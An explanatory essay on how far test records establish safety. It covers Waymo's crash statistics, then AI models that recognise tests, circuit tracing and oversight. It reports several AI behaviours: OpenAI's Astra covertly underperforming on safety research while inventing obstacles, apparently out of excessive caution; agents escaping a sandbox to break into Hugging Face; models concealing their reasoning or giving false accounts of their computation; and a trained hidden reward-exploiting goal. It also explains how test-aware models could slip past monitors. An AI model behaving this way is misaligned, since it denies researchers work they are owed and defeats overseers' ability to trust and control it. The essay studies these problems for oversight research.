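In several American cities, people can take driverless taxis. Most of these belong to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars rely on neural networks, so nobody can fully explain why one brakes or changes lanes when it does. Nobody has tested the cars in a randomised trial, as researchers have done with AI for breast screening, so a passenger's main evidence of their safety is how far they have driven and what happened on those trips.

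### What a clean record can show

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a failure, such as a death. Its true failure rate may not be zero, since a car that fails once in a billion miles would probably also have a clean record after a million. But a high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely. If the chance of failure in each mile is F, the chance of n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF).

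This falls to 5% when nF is ln 20, or about 3, so if F were greater than 3/n, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 3 million miles without a failure, for example, the limit is one failure per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this method to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to bring the upper limit on its death rate down to that level. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

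Each death raises the requirement. A version of the formula that allows for failures gives these figures:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers would usually take far more miles, because chance variation in deaths can hide a small improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was better, and one with a 5% lower rate would need 215 billion. They conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommend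 adding simulations, pilot schemes and rules that change as evidence comes in.

Safety can be measured much sooner by counting injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 3.9 million, and from 11 billion to 161 million. However, a car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still do badly in the rare situations in which people die.

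### Waymo's record

Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. The miles come from ordinary service, not from a test that a system might detect and handle differently. The table shows the rate, per million miles, of crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo and regardless of fault.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
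|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes. At the human benchmark rate, they would have had about 1,023. These rates put the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile ride at about 1 in 300,000 in a Waymo, compared with 1 in 53,000 for the human benchmark.

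Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him, then drove off. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a given driver could not have prevented. If this death counts, Waymo would need at least 435 million miles.

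### Where the human figure comes from

The human rate in the table varies more than threefold between areas, but Waymo's rate varies much less. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo's researchers worked out the human rate.

They started with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. The researchers then raised the human crash count because the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

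They also had to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo's rate per car with human crashes per mile would, in this example, make human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82% less common for Waymo, and the researchers made no such allowance for those.

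### Independent checks and criticism

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' accounts of their driverless cars' crashes and kept those they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

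The judgments were subjective, and the study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, but such different methods gave similar results, which is reassuring. The results agree less well for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They used a wider area that included Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes, but the 90% figure for San Francisco in the table above partly reflects the choice of benchmark.

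Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it may not be safer than a careful, sober person. That comparison matters to someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data on taxi drivers. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

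Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new cars are being compared with human-driven cars, many of which are old, so the lower accident rate may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

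With 182 crashes, chance could shift Waymo's injury rate by about 15% either way, and more human driving would hardly change that. Infobae's observation that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year therefore matters less than it seems.

According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Events that autumn strengthened his criticism.

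### Closed lanes on the freeway

All of Waymo's comparisons with human drivers concern city streets. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (edge cases are rare and awkward situations). An engineering director added that higher speeds make collisions more severe.

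Construction zones soon proved to be one of these situations. At least 13 Waymos drove onto closed stretches of freeway, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June, which meant updating their software. The cars returned to freeways in July.

Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes again, 11 times from 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three cars drove into a construction closure south of San Francisco on 5 November. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that another car tried the next day to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 9 November, three more cars entered coned-off lanes, although Waymo had changed its operations three days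 earlier to keep its cars away from closures.

On 11 November California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day but continued to serve city streets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes, which Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had been following the officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

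Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes, even one that included freeways. But 11 entries into closed lanes without an injury are weak evidence that such entries are safe. By the same reasoning as before, the chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 24%.

### Why past miles may not describe future ones

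A good average can hide a serious weakness in conditions a car rarely meets. Suppose one mile in 1,000 involves a condition in which a car crashes 100 times as often as usual. This raises its average crash rate by only about 10%. If the car then moves to roads where one mile in ten involves that condition, it will crash about ten times as often as before, though the car itself hasn't changed. The move from city streets to freeways was a distribution shift of this kind, and so is a move to a snowy city, which Waymo's record does not cover.

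The formula 3/n also treats every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as the three cars on 5 November did. A million miles on familiar streets are therefore much weaker evidence of safety in an unfamiliar situation than the formula might suggest.

The software also changes, and Waymo combines the miles driven by all its versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. The human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before its own record showed that it was no worse than people. Waymo says it tests each version against a set of safety requirements before release. Passengers in the first weeks of a new version therefore rely mostly on those tests and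 on the new version being similar to the old ones.

An update may also fail to fix the fault it was meant for. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the school district reported at least five more violations after Waymo told it the problem was fixed. A year later, federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

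### Fleets that learn

Waymo's defenders can reply that the company can change how its whole fleet drives after one incident, which is not possible with human drivers. When someone drives into floodwater and survives, the lesson mostly stays with that person. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company had put interim restrictions on all 3,791 affected cars by the end of that day. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, Waymo described its November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology for more complex driving.

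People also fail in unfamiliar conditions, such as when they drive into floods or past road-closure signs. We would need to know how often they do this before concluding that Waymo is worse. Crash records don't help, because they leave out drivers who enter a closed lane and get out safely. If Waymo's city safety record is roughly accurate, replacing its cars with average human drivers because of the freeway incidents would lead to more injuries on city streets.

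This is a good argument for letting the cars keep driving on city streets, where the evidence is strong, but a weak one for letting them back onto freeways. A fast update helps only if it works, and the fix for construction zones had already failed once. Because Waymo controls its cars centrally, it can correct thousands of them in a day, but a bad update could give them all a new fault just as quickly.

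California's order follows this division, since it bars the cars from freeways until Waymo shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Total miles are the wrong measure of this, because most freeway miles contain no closure. Waymo is still testing on freeways with people behind the wheel, who could record every closure the cars meet. If the cars handled 300 in a row correctly without help, the upper limit on their failure rate would be about 1% per closure, assuming the software stayed the same and future closures resembled those 300. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still drive into up to about ten of them.

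## Language models that can be inspected only in part and may notice tests

The text given to a language model often contains clues that it is being tested, such as a company that may not exist or a password left conveniently in plain view. A model that detects such clues can behave well in tests and differently in ordinary use. By contrast, a driverless car cannot detect which miles will count in a safety study, and AlphaFold2 receives the same kind of input in a competition as in everyday research.

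In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. Engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for the code and read it. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training without any developer wanting it to, and that ability will be spread across billions of numbers rather than written in readable code.

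A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can notice tests. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real uses. If it behaves the same way in tests, testers have a 95% chance of seeing the harmful behaviour at least once in 300 tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, they need 3,000 tests for the same chance, and if it recognises every test, no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

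### Signs that models notice tests

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks about being tested. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made many more such remarks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also puts less of its reasoning into words, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. According to OpenAI's November safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's next version showed even more signs of awareness.

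Good test results are harder to interpret when a model notices that it is being tested. Noticing is not itself misbehaviour, since learner drivers know when they are taking a driving test and most go on to drive safely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits, but a model that had only learned to recognise this kind of test would also score 0%.

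Testers can respond by making tests look more like real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worked with Anthropic to find out whether several Claude models would sabotage safety research. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) describes 270 test scenarios, which varied the purpose of the research, the task, and whether the model was working on itself or on another model. In an earlier check, models could hardly tell the test environment from records of the institute's real work. But the task itself can still arouse suspicion. For example, a request to help make a model care less about its own survival may look like a test even if the surrounding files are realistic.

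### How circuit tracing works

If a model may behave differently in tests than it does elsewhere, the obvious alternative is to look inside it. Reading single neurons reveals little, because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this problem developed at Anthropic.

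They begin by building a replacement model, a partial copy of the network made of more readable pieces. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons that process the information at each word. The replacement model keeps the attention layers and swaps the neurons for features, which are easier to label. During training, the copy adjusts itself to make this quantity small:

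‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features).

Here y is the output of the original neurons, ŷ is the copy's approximation of it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term makes the copy accurate. The second keeps all but about a hundred of the millions of features switched off at each word.

The best copy of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the copy and the original, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives the original's output, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their influence shows how much of the computation remains unexplained.

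Researchers next build a graph of how the features influence one another. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them, and a feature's total input is the sum of these influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers then look at texts in which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group features with similar meanings.

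*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin", so the model is not simply reciting a memorised sentence. A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes.

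This is still a hypothesis about the copy, so the last step is to test it on the original model. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features, the original model answered "Sacramento".

Such a check has limits. The researchers suppress a feature by pushing its activity below zero, which never happens naturally, so their interventions are open to the objection that Che and Li raised about steering the "unknown entity" feature. The way the intervention works also guarantees some of the predicted effects. The answer "Sacramento" is still better evidence than these objections might suggest, because the researchers could predict that particular wrong answer from the graph, and a model that was merely disrupted would be unlikely to name the correct capital of a different state.

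### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. Nobody programmed it to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that it computes the sum along two paths at once.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path works out only the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table gives a sum that ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, the estimate can be off by almost 5 without making the answer wrong.

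The last-digit feature is also active in texts that do not look like sums, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model uses the feature for 6 + 9 to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. Testing the model on sums alone would not have shown that it uses the same mechanism for these tasks.

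The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do them by a separate process that gave it no information about its own method. Its account resembles those of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings without mentioning position, and it shows that asking a model how it works cannot replace examining its internal computation.

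### What a partial reading can show

Circuit tracing can show that a model's account of its own reasoning is false. Anthropic describes asking Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily work out. Claude said that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the model. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that led to it. In another experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to have the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the program that scored its answers. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers could see features connected with those biases inside the model.

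Showing that a model has no such fault is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In a study of rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the others or the copy had lacked the right features.

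An inspection can give strong evidence that a model has a hidden goal but only weak evidence that it has none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an inspection would find such a goal 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A detection would prove that the goal exists, but an inspection that found nothing would lower the chance only from 10% to about 7%.

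Several gaps further weaken a clean result. The method fixes the attention patterns, so it can trace information from one word to another but cannot explain why the model moved it there. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so if a certain phrase would trigger bad behaviour, a graph for a prompt without that phrase may contain no trace of it. Researchers can study the copy's connections directly, without choosing a prompt, but these are often harder to interpret. Moore's theorem limits only what people can learn from outside. It would not apply to a complete reading of the inside, but it still applies to one with error nodes and unexplained attention patterns.

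Inspection is also laborious. In 2025, it took people a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, but an agent may write thousands of words before it finishes a task. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that existing methods suit single components but not an agent as a whole. An agent might save a note, read it an hour later and change its plan, and a graph of one word in its final answer would reveal little about those steps.

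As of late 2026, none of this work had replaced reading what models write. Transformer reports that when Astra came out, OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak said that being able to monitor a model's chain of thought was a core part of the company's strategy and had "no good substitute now". Monitoring was also getting harder. OpenAI said that Astra was more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning, although it could not yet do so consistently on complicated problems.

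### Worse work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company first noticed this on 20 August, two weeks before releasing the model. Staff said that Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model, which made quick progress.

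OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that had the same code but different names, comments and documentation, which presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work looked like capabilities research, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

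The loss would be hard to spot without such a comparison. On a task with ten graded items, it is a drop from an average of 1.6 completed items to one.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the report as saying that OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, and that most of the sessions staff complained about contained no obvious decision to do less. OpenAI removed runs from the comparison in stages to see what the gap depended on.

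| Runs included | Gap in graded items completed |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| No open refusals | 5 points |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that the gap is related to ethical doubts. It does not prove that the doubts caused the gap, because removing those runs may also have removed the tasks that were most troublesome for other reasons.

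OpenAI did not find the cause, although its researchers had full access to the network and its training history. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In some tests, one of the programs that gave out rewards gave higher ones for quietly doing less than for either refusing or doing the whole job, but the researchers could not establish that it was responsible. They also suspected a set of training examples. When they subtracted the changes those examples had made to the network's numbers, the gap disappeared. But subtracting the changes is not the same as training the model without the examples, and further experiments did not show that the examples alone explained the behaviour.

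People disagreed about what the finding meant. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, and thought the simplest explanation was excessive caution. Some of the tasks involved training models to evade monitors, which a cautious model might well dislike. Telling Astra to be careful also widened the gap by half. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares of MIRI took the surprise as a sign that developers do not know what is happening inside their models.

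The explanation from caution is plausible, but it does little to help someone who has to rely on the work. A researcher whose experiment fails because the model withheld a fix without saying so may conclude that the idea was bad. The problem could also affect interpretability research, since Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI assistance might be needed to interpret longer graphs. If the assistant did less than its best, researchers would understand less of the network and might blame the method.

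### The warning from Horvitz and West

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL. They warned that the time left to keep AI intelligible is shrinking. According to Pettersen's summary in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), their concern is that without a sustained effort, people may come to depend on systems they neither understand nor govern well.

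刘 (2026), in *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, sets out the three trends behind the warning:

- AI systems increasingly help to design other AI systems, by searching among possibilities that defy human intuition.
- AI systems increasingly deal with one another, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning.
- AI systems are learning more about people, and may come to understand us better than we understand them.

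Horvitz and West fear that AI will tell people what they expect to hear, and that people will lose the habit of questioning it. They think people need to monitor both what AI does and how it changes their own aims and judgements.

Test awareness fits the third trend well, because a model that recognises tests has learned something about how people test, while the testers may not know how it does so. The first trend also has support, as GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It is less certain that the window is closing, because that depends on how fast both the tools and the models improve. The two paths for addition were as hidden as the rest of the network until somebody built a method that could find them. Horvitz and West themselves believe there is still time.

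### The case for relying on behaviour and institutions

Others doubt that people need to understand the inside of an AI system at all. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that physicists have long used simulations that nobody could follow in practice. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, would base trust on a system's demonstrated competence, on claims that others can test, and on institutions that track where information came from. They side with the computational reliabilists on when a system's outputs are justified.

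A physics simulation behaves the same whoever is watching, but a language model may not, so the comparison with physics is stronger when the evidence about the model comes from use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model studies how users respond in order to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. Because the evidence comes from real conversations, it matters less whether a model can recognise a test. Astra's poor work on safety research was also discovered through use, without anyone needing to inspect its circuits.

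Institutions can add checks that do not depend on any one company or method. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI welcomed the confirmation that its reasoning models had done best. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolated computers with no live internet access, monitoring, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Isolation can limit the damage whatever the model's goals, although it failed in the Hugging Face incident.

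If three layers of oversight each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, together they miss one in a thousand. But a model that recognised tests and kept its intentions out of its written reasoning could get past both the testers and the monitors. Those two layers would then fail together, and all three would miss closer to one problem in a hundred.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts could require an agency to have its AI system inspected and the results reviewed, much as they now check that an agency has done the proper scientific analysis. The reasoning of human officials is also opaque, so the law mostly checks whether they followed the right procedure. But an AI system's workings are open to inspection in a way that a brain's are not. A judge would not have to understand the network, but the inspection would have to be good enough to find the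 faults that matter.

Evidence from use is limited because somebody has to notice the fault. Astra's users at OpenAI were experts, and one of them had a second model that quickly finished the stalled project. Someone with less knowledge and only one model might have decided the task was too hard.
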